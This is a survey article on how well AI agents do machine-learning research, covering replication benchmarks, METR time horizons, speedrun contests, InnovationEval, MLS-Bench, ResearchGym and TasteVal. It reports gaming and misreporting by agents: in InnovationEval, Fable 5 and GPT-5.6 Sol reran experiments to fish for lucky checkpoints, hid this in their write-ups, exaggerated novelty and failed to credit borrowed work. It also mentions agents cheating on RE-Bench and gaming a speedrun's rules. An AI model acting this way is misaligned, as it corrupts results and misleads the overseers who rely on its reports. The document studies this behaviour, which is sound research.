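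But the same judge supplied both the reward and the test scores, so Faraday may partly have learned what that judge scores highly. To check, Falck and colleagues showed people 41 sets of attempts in which the judge had scored Faraday at least 0.2 higher than both rivals. People ranked Faraday first in 71% of them, compared with the 33% expected by chance. They therefore mostly agreed with the judge where it most clearly favoured Faraday, but the check didn't test whether people would prefer Faraday on average.

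Faraday showed good judgment in the examples with the largest margins. In one, a network failed to train, and Codex tried to set its weights by hand to get the right output. Faraday stopped it and found a training recipe that worked. Falck and colleagues conclude from such cases that Faraday is the more rigorous scientist. The average scores on the training tasks support a narrower conclusion. Faraday did better at reproducing claims, matching figures and using its budget, but only about as well as Claude at following the paper's method and reporting honestly.

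### From replication to original research

Falck and colleagues see replication as a first step towards innovation. A paper leaves out many details and most of the failed attempts, so an agent replicating it has to form guesses and test them. To shrink an experiment, the agent also has to work out which parts matter. Many human researchers start by repeating known results. Inherent's announcement, *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026), gives the example of the physicist Michael Faraday, who repeated other people's experiments in 1821 to write a review and invented the electric motor while doing so.

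Falck and colleagues also tested Faraday on 20 imagined results. Half kept a paper's claim but changed the dataset, and half changed the claim, usually to its opposite. The judge preferred Faraday to GPT-5.5 on 19 of them, but Falck and colleagues caution that they never checked the judge against people on such tasks. The reversed claims also make a high score hard to interpret. One says that pretraining makes a model of crystals worse, when the original paper found that it helps. If the original is right, a good scientist should fail to reproduce the reversed result and report the failure. The comparison doesn't show whether a high score came from doing that or from finding a set-up that produces the requested curve.

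Replication tasks also leave out much of what makes original research difficult. The agent does not have to choose the question or the method, and the paper usually describes the result, so the agent knows when its experiment is working. The ResearchGym benchmark withholds the paper's method, which leaves more for the agent to work out. Nearly every claim in Replica is probably true, because the papers are famous, so an agent can do well there without learning when to give up on an idea.

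Falck and colleagues estimate that three major conferences could supply 36,000 new tasks a year, but some of those results won't replicate, and the judge would have to recognise when a failure to replicate is the correct answer. The designers of a simulation can know whether an effect is real, which nobody knows about a new paper. *Openhagen Worlds* (2026) gives an agent data from a simulated laboratory, a claimed effect, the smallest effect that would matter and a budget for new experiments. A verifier checks the agent's decision about the claim, but the agent is learning to judge effects that somebody has programmed.

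## How well do AI agents optimise a given research score?

The simplest way to test an AI agent as a researcher is to give it a working program, a score and a budget, and see how far it improves the score. In 2024, METR released RE-Bench, a set of seven such tasks in machine learning. One was to make a fine-tuning script faster without changing what it does. On each task, the starting program scored 0 and a strong reference solution scored 1. METR also collected 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 human experts. *WeirdML Time Horizons* points out that these experts could use language models for help.

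With two hours per task, the best agents of the time scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours, spread over several attempts, they scored twice as high as the best agent. The agents wrote and tested programs much faster than the experts, but their scores improved less with extra time. METR (2026) notes that humans also overtook agents when given more time in PaperBench, a 2025 test of replicating papers.

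### METR's results in November 2026

METR's time horizon comes from tasks that a model either passes or fails. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method, which starts by estimating how long each task takes a human expert. METR then fits a logistic curve to each model's successes and failures, which can be written as

$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{b}}$$

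where $t$ is the human time for the task, $h$ is the model's time horizon and $b$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When $t=h$, the chance of success is 50%. A long horizon doesn't mean that a model is reliable on tasks of that length. If $b$ were 1, a model with a 27-hour horizon would succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 7 hours.

The method works only while some tasks are too hard for the best models. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its collection to 228 tasks, 31 of which took people eight hours or longer. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the best models could do nearly all of them within weeks. The November update therefore added tasks estimated to take people much longer, as well as more open-ended ones, at which models are still weaker than at coding (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable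 Tasks*, 2026).

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers. They estimate that these horizons double about every 3.6 months, or grow roughly tenfold a year. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people who tried them. In 2024, experts needed only eight hours to overtake the best agents.

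The growth rate is more certain than the horizon itself. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for errors in the human times, which sometimes come from only a few attempts, or from a rough estimate when nobody succeeded. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But if the human times were all wrong in the same direction, by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3, which would put the 27-hour figure anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. METR may also have given the harder tasks to stronger people, a bias that ErnestScribbler couldn't test and that might change the growth rate too.

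Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) examined results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking 2 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Above 30 minutes, difficulty for AI rose almost steadily with human time, so the unevenness at shorter times doesn't explain the recent growth in time horizons.

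### A trial with two generations of model

A time horizon measures what a model can do alone, but most researchers work with a model. METR used to measure how much AI helps developers by randomly assigning their tasks to be done with or without it. Its first trial, with data from early 2025, found that AI made experienced developers 20% slower. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains why a second trial, which began that August, gave unreliable results. Many developers did not take part because they no longer wanted to work without AI, which probably made the benefit look smaller than it was. Others ran several agents at once, so nobody could tell how long a single task had taken them.

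METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that avoids the first problem by giving everyone AI. METR randomly assigned participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. All participants had eight hours of active human time to make a fine-tuning script run as fast as possible. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached after eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

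This is the gain from a newer model over an older one, so the gain over working without AI could be much larger. It is also specific to the end point of the comparison. Optimisation usually slows down as the easy improvements run out, and a slightly faster script can then correspond to hours of extra work. A comparison at the two-hour mark might have given quite a different ratio.

The pilot covers only one task, and its score is about as easy to measure as any in AI research. If work like this takes a quarter of a researcher's time, doing it 1.8 times as fast speeds up the whole job by 12.5%, by Amdahl's law. The count of active human hours also leaves out computing costs, which matter to a company short of chips.

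### Propose, run, keep or discard

An agent can also work on a score with nobody present. In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy set an agent to improve nanochat, his project for training small language models. Garry's List describes the system, called autoresearch, as three files. One prepares the data, and the agent may not touch it. The second, of about 630 lines, contains the model, the optimiser and the training loop, and the agent can edit it freely. In the third, a person writes instructions that shape the agent's research strategy. The agent then repeats a simple cycle:

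1. It proposes a change and edits the training file.
2. It trains the model for up to five minutes.
3. It measures the loss on text held back from training.
4. If the loss has fallen, it keeps the change and builds on it. Otherwise it goes back to the previous version.

In one run of 83 experiments, the agent kept 15 changes. Most of them adjusted settings, such as the learning rates or how much of the preceding text some layers could use. The agent also halved the amount of text processed per update, which fits more updates into the same time. A change like that may work better under a five-minute limit than in a long training run.

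In a longer, two-day run, the agent tried about 700 changes, and about 20 lowered the loss. Some of these corrected oversights in code that Karpathy had already tuned by hand. The Bitcoin Street Journal (2026) mentions a missing scaling factor in the attention mechanism, the part of the network that relates words to one another, and a set of weights that lacked regularisation, a standard way to limit overfitting.

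Karpathy then applied all 20 changes to a network with 24 layers instead of 12. The time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, fell 11%, from 2.02 to 1.80 hours, according to gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026). Fortune (2026) points out, though, that the larger model was still fairly small.

This test on a second model is better evidence than the number of changes kept, because a loop that keeps every improvement will also keep some lucky results. Suppose that none of the 700 changes had any effect and the loss varied only by chance. The first change would have a 1 in 2 chance of beating the starting score, the second a 1 in 3 chance of beating both earlier scores, and so on. The expected number of worthless changes kept would be

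$$\frac12+\frac13+\cdots+\frac1{701}\approx 6.1$$

The 11% saving suggests that much of the progress was real, because changes that only looked good through luck in a five-minute run wouldn't make a different model train faster. But Karpathy tested the 20 changes together, so some of them may do nothing.

### Agents and people on the same contest

The NanoGPT speedrun allows agents to be compared with years of human effort. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 77 records cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. METR (2026) classified each record by how original its main idea was. Four are credited to an AI agent and a person together, and none of these contains a deep idea. One of the agents did discover that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting for months.

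Shallow ideas can still produce large gains. METR attributes about 21-fold of the 31-fold speed-up to shallow and moderate contributions, such as switching to a newly released software library. An agent that could find only such improvements would still be useful, at least until it had found them all.

Agents have improved quickly even at reproducing other people's improvements. In each of 19 tasks, *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, from 2025, gave agents the code for one speedrun record and asked them to reproduce the next. They struggled even with detailed hints. By September 2026, METR (2026) was using a constrained version of the speedrun as one of five pre-release tests to help judge whether Claude Opus 5.5 would dramatically accelerate AI research.

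In July 2026, METR proposed an "expenditure horizon" to compare agents with people at equal cost. This is the budget at which an agent and a human achieve the same improvement, with the agent better value at smaller budgets and the human at larger ones. Interviews with two prolific contributors suggested that a 1% improvement to the speedrun takes a person about 16 hours, or $2,400 at $150 an hour, which METR rounded to $2,500.

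METR then started six long agent runs from record 78. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but their final programs were no faster than the starting point when METR timed them again. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements. The expenditure horizons ranged from zero to about $3,000, which at METR's human rate buys an improvement of little more than 1%. The maintainer judged about 70% of the better models' changes good enough to merge.

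A company is unlikely to get around this limit by running the agent again whenever it reaches its horizon. METR compares the problem to picking apples. An agent that can reach only the lower branches will pick those faster than a person, but little will be left for a second run on the same tree. The low horizons might also reflect METR's set-up, in which the agents always had four machines of H100 chips available and ran many experiments, probably inefficiently. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. METR doubts that cheaper runs would change the horizons much, because the curves had flattened.

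Newer models keep improving their scores for longer. The AI company Prime Intellect ran 18 models on a related contest about optimisers, in which a lower score is better. The baseline scores 3,290 and the human record is 2,600. The table shows how much of that gap some of the models closed in their best runs. The 24-hour shares are calculated from the scores in Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*.

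| Model | Experiments | Days | Gap closed in 24 hours | Gap closed in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 811 | 8.7 | 41% | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 292 | 2.9 | 36% | 54% |
| Kimi K3 | 713 | 5.1 | 22% | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 427 | 3.0 | 16% | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 963 | 6.1 | 19% | 36% |
| GPT-5.5 | 185 | 1.1 | 8% | 8% |

Fable 5 made as much progress after its first day as during it, unlike the agents on RE-Bench. The number of experiments explains little, since GPT-5.6 Sol ran three times as many as Opus 5 but closed much less of the gap. The choice of experiments or the quality of the code seems to matter more. The software around the model also makes some difference, as Kimi K3 reached 52% with another agent program.

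No model in the comparison beat the human record. Catching up with a record may also be easier than setting one, because published solutions can end up in a model's training data. Starting from the latest record prevents an agent from copying later entries, but METR points out that the agent may still have read about useful methods elsewhere.

### The choice of score

Together, these tests are strong evidence that agents can do useful research when they have a score to optimise that a program can check in minutes. They provide much less evidence about research in general, because METR picks problems that suit the method. It looks for a well-defined score, steady past progress and easy verification, and warns that each requirement simplifies AI research and could make agents look more useful than they are. Even an important field would make a poor test if it advanced through occasional breakthroughs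 after months of failure.

People had also done some of the research before the agents started. Karpathy decided that the loss after five minutes of training was worth lowering, and that the changes were worth testing on a larger model. If he had chosen a score that didn't carry over, the agent could have spent two days improving it without producing anything useful. An agent may also find a way to cheat, as some have on RE-Bench. Raising a score by any available means is also a different test from inventing a method. Early evidence in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) suggests that AI cannot yet invent methods well enough to automate the field.

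A well-chosen score can still lead to important discoveries. Human contributors invented the Muon optimiser for the NanoGPT speedrun, and developers later used it to train much larger models, including Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. METR expects some work on leading models to take few resources to check as well, such as making them run more efficiently or improving them after pretraining.

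## Can AI agents invent new machine-learning methods?

An agent can speed up a training run with many small adjustments. *An apple picking model for AI R and D* quotes Karpathy as saying that his agent's changes to nanochat were real but not yet novel research. Larger advances, such as the transformer and the Muon optimiser, were new methods. A program can score a new method the same way it scores an adjusted setting. If agents needed only a checkable score, they should be able to both tune methods and invent them.

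### Matching an invention the agents had never seen

Epoch AI's InnovationEval tests whether AI agents can match the gains from a method people have already invented. Owen asked agents to develop a new post-training technique, a way to improve a language model after pretraining, and compared their gains over a strong existing method with those of Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). SDPO's inventors published it in January 2026, too late for the agents to have learned about it in training.

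SDPO addresses a weakness of RLVR, which gives the model only one number per attempt. Many environments also return text explaining why an attempt failed, as SDPO's inventors point out in an abstract reproduced by ScienceToStartup. In SDPO the model uses this text to act as its own teacher. *On-Policy Self-Distillation for RL* (Zhoutong, 2026) presents this approach as a complement to ordinary reinforcement learning. If a program crashes because a loop runs one step too far, the model, given the error message, assigns a lower probability to the faulty loop limit it wrote. Training moves the model towards these revised probabilities, so it becomes less likely to make the same mistake when it has no error message.

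Owen gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each, in sandboxes without internet access. The agents had to think of ideas, write the code, run the experiments and decide what to try next. Sol got a small improvement, apparently by copying earlier methods it had access to. On a generous reading, it achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but its method made training much slower. When Owen compared scores at similar training times and left out gains from outside the task's scope, Sol's share fell to 15%. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

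Both agents still reported progress. When they got stuck, they repeated almost identical training runs, which can make a useless method look good by chance. The transcripts show that both recognised this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of a model). Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some of the metrics, and Sol's didn't mention them at all. Owen considers this likely reward hacking, but can't tell how much was deliberate cheating and how much was confusion.

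The write-ups also exaggerated how new the methods were. They described in detail mechanisms that did very little, and barely acknowledged earlier work, even where an agent's reasoning showed that it had borrowed from that work. A person therefore had to check every result, which removes much of the benefit of automating the research. A training environment would also need to check results, because one that rewarded the score an agent reported would have rewarded Fable 5 for noise. It would have to retrain the model with new random seeds, so every attempt would take more computation.

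Knowing the published method, SDPO, helped agents less than one might expect. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.1, both released while Owen was finishing the study, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. Astra partially reconstructed SDPO and used a method based on it to achieve the highest score of any agent. It didn't credit the paper, although it had searched the starting code for the name "SDPO". Fable 5.1 also tried SDPO but abandoned it after several disappointing experiments. Fable 5 fell short of the published result even when Owen gave it the text of the paper.

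Fable 5.1's version of SDPO didn't work, although the method itself does, so the right idea scored poorly in the agent's experiments. An agent rewarded on those scores would learn to avoid the idea instead of looking for the mistake in its code.

These results rest on a single target, which may have been unusually hard to find. The comparison also favours people, because researchers publish the methods that worked. Many human teams with 3,000 GPU-hours would also have failed to match SDPO. Fable 5 may also have been held back, because Anthropic deliberately limited its help with developing leading language models, according to METR's *Q* (2026), a note on whether AI has sped up discovery. But Anthropic's examples are pretraining, distributed training and chip design, so the limits may not have affected a post-training task.

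### A wider test with 140 targets

Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MLS-Bench*, set agents 140 tasks in 12 areas, ranging from language models to robotics and causal reasoning. Each task asks for a better version of one component, such as an optimiser or a training objective. The agent gets complete code for at least three strong human methods, including the best one that Lyu and colleagues could reproduce. The benchmark blocks several ways to raise a score without inventing anything:

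- The agent can't change settings that all methods share, such as the batch size. It can change settings that belong to its own method, such as the learning-rate schedule of a new optimiser.
- It can edit only as much of the code as the human methods need. Lyu and colleagues rebuilt each of those methods within the same limits and checked that it reproduced its published results.
- The scorer counts the model's parameters and rejects models above a limit.
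- Every method has to work in at least three settings, such as different datasets or model sizes.
- The agent can't search the web, and recalling a known method is unlikely to help because the best one is already there to beat.

Lyu and colleagues shrank some of the experiments to reduce computation, but only if the human methods still ranked in the same order as in the published results. Running all 140 tasks once takes about 705 hours on an H100 chip, an average of about five hours per task.

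On each measure, the worst human method scores 0 and the best scores 50. If a measure has no upper limit, a method that beats the worst one by twice as much as the best human method does scores 80. The score for a task is the geometric mean over its $K$ settings:

$$S=\left(S_1 S_2\cdots S_K\right)^{1/K}$$

A method that scores 90 in two settings and 5 in the third gets 34 overall, whereas an ordinary average would give it 62. The scoring therefore penalises methods that work only in some settings. It is also why the best human methods average 42.6 instead of 50, since often no single method is best on every measure.

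Each agent could take up to 20 actions, including three tests. The last column below shows the number of areas where the agent's average score matched or beat that of the best human methods.

| Model | Score at first test | Final score | Areas matched, out of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28.1 | 36.0 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.5 | 34.9 | 3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 19.5 | 27.8 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 18.1 | 26.3 | 0 |
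| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 16.5 | 23.2 | 0 |

The five agents matched the human methods in 6 of 60 cases. Opus 4.6 did best in optimisation and theory, where it scored 50.1 against 41.3 for people. But every agent had access to the best human method's code, and resubmitting that code unchanged would have scored 42.6 on average, which is better than the agents did overall by trying something new.

Lyu and colleagues conclude that agents are better at tuning than at inventing, but the evidence comes mainly from the weaker models. Those models scored higher when told to make engineering improvements instead of inventing a new method, especially after several rounds. Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did about equally well with either instruction. When Lyu and colleagues removed the limit on model size, some agents beat the human score simply by building a larger model.

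Experts who read the submissions found that agents mostly recombined parts of the methods they had been shown and presented the result as new. Human researchers do this too, often successfully. The agents rarely invented a new component, and when they did, they usually gave no reason why it should help.

People may spend months on a method, so three tests are very few. Lyu and colleagues therefore gave Gemini 3.1 Pro many more attempts on tasks that run quickly. Its best score rose on the easier tasks but soon levelled off, and it never reached the human level on a hard deep-learning task.

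Giving agents more freedom in how they used computing power didn't help most of them either. On five pretraining tasks, Lyu and colleagues replaced two of the three full-size tests with an equal amount of computing power that agents could use on smaller models. Only GPT-5.4 improved. Opus 4.6 used its share aggressively and did worse than before.

### How often an attempt succeeds

In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) ran an agent on the same tasks several times, which gives a rough success rate. From 1,387 papers at leading 2025 conferences, they chose five whose results a program could score on one GPU. For each, they kept the data, the scoring program and the earlier methods, and removed the paper's own method. They checked that putting the method back gave roughly the published scores. The agent could search the web only for material from before October 2024, and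 they blocked 160 addresses connected with the papers.

An agent running on GPT-5 tried each task three times, with 12 hours and $10 worth of model use per attempt. It beat the best earlier method in 1 of 15 attempts. With so few attempts, the true rate could be from under 1% to about 32%. Claude Code with Opus 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2 had similar difficulties.

In the successful attempt, the agent worked on a method for explaining which parts of a time series led a model to its prediction. Its solution also beat the human one on balance. It scored 0.589 on one of the two main measures, against 0.463 for the human method, but its 0.525 on the other was below both the human method (0.602) and the earlier one (0.573). The agent found a different idea from the paper's, kept track of its results and changed one thing at a time. In most other attempts, it committed early to an approach and kept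 adjusting it without checking that the basic set-up worked.

Garikaparthi and colleagues gave the agent a short description of the missing method to find out whether it lacked ideas or failed to carry them out. It still didn't beat the earlier methods. In one reinforcement-learning task, it followed the hint and planned to train a generator of artificial experience, but the generator never produced any data. The agent trained anyway and scored 71, compared with 4,101 for the human method. But bad code can't explain every failure. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, newer agents finished the engineering without help and still made little progress on the research questions.

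### The problem of rare success

A program can score all of these tasks, so in that sense their results are verifiable. But a verifier can identify a good method only after an agent has produced one, and when agents rarely succeed, there are few successes to reinforce in training.

If the reward depended only on beating the earlier method, then at ResearchGym's success rate of 1 in 15, about 58% of groups of eight attempts would contain no success to learn from. Garikaparthi and colleagues say ResearchGym's tasks are too hard for direct training experiments because only the leading models make any progress on them.

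Mathematical problems can be just as hard to solve, but failed attempts at them take less compute. If a model solves a competition problem once in a thousand attempts, a developer has to generate and check about a thousand answers, without running any experiments. If one research attempt in a hundred matched SDPO and each attempt used 3,000 GPU-hours, a single success would take 300,000 GPU-hours on average, or 600,000 dollars at 2 dollars per hour. Training would need many successes on many different problems. Lyu and colleagues call this the challenge of "scalable discovery under unscalable verification".

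A graded score reduces the problem, because an attempt that achieves 15% of SDPO's gain can score higher than one that achieves nothing. But partial credit also changes what the agent learns, because the easiest way to gain a few percent is to tune an existing method or repeat a run until it comes out well. Sol and Fable 5 did both even without partial credit. An original idea may do worse than the old method until somebody has worked on it for weeks.

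Reinforcement learning also needs varied attempts, since it can favour a better approach only if some of them use it. Garikaparthi and colleagues examined more than 20 attempts at one of their tasks, teaching a model new categories without making it forget old ones. The agents gave their methods different names, but every method combined small add-on weights with a penalty for changing important old ones. Reinforcement learning on these attempts could favour the best version of that approach, but it could not reward a different approach.

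Lyu and colleagues let a model with 35 billion parameters update its weights from the results of its own experiments on two tasks. Each task had three settings, and they scored the model on two of them during training and hid the third. Its scores on those two settings held steady or rose, while its score on the hidden one fell. The model had learned to fit the settings it was scored on instead of finding a better method. The experiment covered only two tasks and one fairly small model, so it is weak evidence of what a large company could achieve.

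An agent can start learning to solve the hardest problems before it has solved any of them. No developer could have rewarded a model for proving VP ≠ VNP before it had found a proof, but models learned from easier problems and the skill carried over. AI research might work the same way, with agents training on methods that are easy to rediscover before they move on to harder ones. Methods like SDPO could also help, because they let a model learn from failed attempts. But a poor loss curve is less informative than a program's error message, because it doesn't show whether the idea, the code or the settings were at fault.

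### How quickly scores are rising

Most of this evidence comes from models that are already old by the field's standards. Owen expects that models from a year earlier would have done far worse on InnovationEval, and describes progress as exceptionally fast. Even a modest rise in the success rate can make training much easier. If the rate rose from 1 in 15 to 1 in 5, the share of groups of eight attempts with no success would fall from 58% to 17%. The rate could rise even if agents' ideas became no more original, because many attempts failed through poor execution, and agents are getting better at writing code and running experiments.

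One sign of change comes from a contest to train an image classifier as fast as possible. According to *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 got most of their gains by cutting training from 10.5 passes through the data to between 9 and 9.75. Fable 5 added new ideas to a faster program written by an AI system from the company Hiverge. METR's note adds that the contest has not acknowledged the resulting time of 1.828 seconds, and that the entry may not have kept to the intent of the rules. As of August 2026, METR saw no clear acceleration in the records for this contest or the NanoGPT speedrun. AI companies may have made faster progress that they haven't published.

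The best results for agents come from tasks with much quicker feedback. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to devise training methods and data that would reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception, without making the model less capable. Each training run took about 30 minutes on one chip. The best of the agents' methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The improvements also carried over to a benchmark that the agents hadn't optimised for and to models up to 4.7 times larger. Starting the agents with the researchers' ideas didn't improve the agents' results.

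This test gave people and agents the same problem, whereas the others compared an ordinary attempt with a published success. But it compared the agents' best methods with what people achieved in one working day, and people might have caught up with more time, as they did on RE-Bench. Still, agents can evidently devise useful training methods when an experiment takes half an hour and public benchmarks measure the goal well. InnovationEval allowed each agent 3,000 GPU-hours, enough for 6,000 half-hour, one-GPU experiments, but far fewer if every idea needs a long training run.

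## Can the choice of experiments be scored by its results?

An agent that can run only a few experiments has to choose them well. This skill is part of research taste. A program can score part of research taste if everything else stays fixed, though people often give it as an example of something no program could check. When two researchers work on the same problem with the same programmer and the same amount of computing power, any difference in their results comes from the experiments they chose, the conclusions they drew, and luck.

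### Separating the researcher from the programmer

Oliver Jaffe and Sherburn used this idea to build TasteVal, a test of experimental taste published in October 2026. The model under test acts as the Researcher. It describes experiments in words and reads reports on the results, but it can't write or run the code. A second agent, the Coder, writes and runs it, always using Claude Opus 4.8. One monitor rejects descriptions so vague that the Coder would have to make research decisions, and another checks the Coder's reports. Each attempt gets 40 hours of computing on one H100 chip and must finish within 120 hours, with no limit on how much the Researcher thinks in that time.

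The eight tasks are secret so that their solutions don't end up in a model's training data, but Jaffe and Sherburn published a task that they had decided not to use. In this task, the Researcher must pick 500 million tokens of training text from a pool of about 5 billion, taken from raw web pages in nine languages. The Coder trains a small model on the selection, and the score is the model's average loss across the languages. Each language counts equally, although the pool has over 100 times as much Chinese as Zulu.

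A sensible first experiment gives every language an equal share of about 55 million tokens, with no filtering, so the 12 million tokens of Zulu have to repeat between four and five times. The result is a baseline for later experiments. The Researcher then has to decide whether to try filtering, different shares or a different learning rate next. The Researcher sees the loss on one set of held-out text, while a second, hidden set determines the final score.

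For comparison, 24 human experts took the Researcher's place, with the same Coder and budgets. They had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Each spent 4 to 16 hours reading about the field beforehand, and none could use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts tried each task, and the best attempt became the human baseline. Each model's result is an average of six attempts per task, so the comparison somewhat favours people.

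### Computing time saved

The main measure is a compute multiplier. Let $s$ be the lower of the two final scores, the expert's or the model's, and let $C(s)$ be the computing time each used to reach it. Then

$$m=\frac{C_{\text{expert}}(s)}{C_{\text{model}}(s)}$$

Whichever of the two finishes with the lower score counts as having used its whole budget. Suppose the expert finishes with a score of 1 after 40 hours, and the model passes 1 after 20 hours and ends at 1.5. The multiplier is 40/20 = 2. If the model instead ends at 0.6, a score the expert passed after 10 hours, the multiplier is 10/40 = 0.25.

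In the first case, the model would have got the same multiplier if it had ended at 3, because the multiplier depends only on how long the model took to pass the expert. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compare the newest models with Opus 5.0 and the oldest with GPT-4, then convert the results into multiples of the expert baseline. The table also gives the final score, a simpler measure on which a deliberately weak solution gets 0 and the expert baseline gets 1.

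| Researcher | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01 to 0.08) | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 (0.06 to 0.21) | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 (0.16 to 0.54) | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45 to 1.78) | 1.01 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77 to 3.02) | 1.13 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75 to 3.70) | 1.09 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15 to 4.37) | 1.14 |

Opus 5.5's multiplier of 2.3 is equivalent to matching the experts after about 17 of the 40 hours. An attempt cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The intervals are wide because there are only eight tasks and a model's multiplier can vary greatly between them. The trend is more reliable than any single multiplier because an unusual task tends to affect all the models in the same way.

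The multiplier of the leading models doubled every 14 months until December 2025, and has doubled every 3.0 months since then (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0). The final score has doubled every 14.6 months since 2023, with no such acceleration.

The two measures conflict less than these rates suggest. The best final score rose by 0.48 in the two and a half years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then by another 0.44 in less than a year between GPT-5.2 and Opus 5.5. The compute multiplier rose roughly eight- to tenfold over each period. The leading models therefore gained points faster, but because the score was already higher, its percentage growth was about as fast as before. Small gains in score can also be worth many hours late in an attempt, when improvements are hard to find. The compute multiplier is more useful for forecasts in which chips limit research, but it exaggerates the improvement in the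 results.

### Taste or metric optimisation?

TasteVal arguably measures only skill at optimising a metric, which is just part of taste, and Jaffe and Sherburn largely concede this. They fixed the problem in advance, so nobody has to decide whether it is worth solving. They also designed the tasks for quick feedback, so scoring usually takes less than ten minutes and has little noise. They think models have improved mainly at shallow and moderate optimisation, such as tuning settings and adapting known methods, and that progress may slow if further gains require new ideas.

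To look for new ideas, the researchers had Claude Fable 5.0 search the literature for the origins of 540 solutions that models had submitted. It found no important new component in any of them, or in about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful attempts. Better attempts mostly combined several published techniques, while weaker ones tuned a single known recipe. The experts invented nothing either. Of their solutions, 72% were combinations, 20% were tuned recipes and 8% modified a known component. With 40 hours and a clear score, there may be little reason to invent anything.

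Another experiment tested how much the models depended on having a metric. In altered versions of four tasks, the Researcher was told that a hidden score existed but not how it worked, and got no feedback from it. The compute multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 for Opus 5.0 and from 0.14 to 0.06 for Opus 4.5. Neither drop is statistically significant with so few tasks, and the experts never tried these versions, so their results might have fallen as much. Both models nearly always built their own test sets. Opus 5.0 often chose public data similar to what it guessed was in the hidden test. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its training data, and scores on that data often predicted the hidden score poorly. Choosing a good substitute for an unknown score is closer to real research than improving a known one, although a person had still chosen the problem.

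The transcripts also show that Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a new random seed, a weakness that the multiplier doesn't reflect. In the strongest human attempts, people first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any gain smaller than that. Fable 5.1 still did well, perhaps because the scores have so little noise. On noisier problems, skipping these repeats could hurt its results much more.

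Developers could train agents on tasks like these, but it would be slow because every attempt takes 40 GPU-hours. Opus 5.5 proposes about 24 experiments per attempt, and a reward based only on the final score wouldn't show which were good choices. But Jaffe and Sherburn suspect that AI companies haven't yet trained models specifically for experimental taste. If so, the recent gains are a by-product of general progress, and direct training might speed them up.

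### What faster-improving taste does to forecasts

In the AI Futures Model, better research taste can be enough to make progress accelerate without more chips, which is called a taste-only singularity. Jaffe and Sherburn replaced the model's guess about how fast taste improves with their own measurement. They found that the taste multiplier doubled with every 4.6 points on Epoch AI's capability index, compared with about 8 points in the settings that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the model's developers, used in August 2026. This change raised the chance of a taste-only singularity from 51% to 88% and moved the median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028.

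They call these results naive extrapolations, not forecasts, because the results depend on several conditions. The recent trend has to continue. Taste has to improve as fast in research on thousands of chips as it does on one chip with quick scoring. The parts of taste that TasteVal leaves out, such as choosing problems, have to improve at the same rate. That last condition is probably the least likely to hold. In the *AI Takeoff* post's version of the same model, slow progress at finding metrics that bring real value was enough to delay the result by 20 months.

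Jaffe and Sherburn also tried their estimate in Tom Cunningham and colleagues' economic model of when AI could keep speeding up its own progress. With research fully automated, AI could do this in most of the plausible settings. If a third of research spending still went to people, it could do so only in the upper half of those settings, and in none of them once experiments took more than about 30% of spending. So even very good experimental taste might not be enough to keep progress speeding up if people still had to choose the problems.

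### Predicting the winner before the experiment

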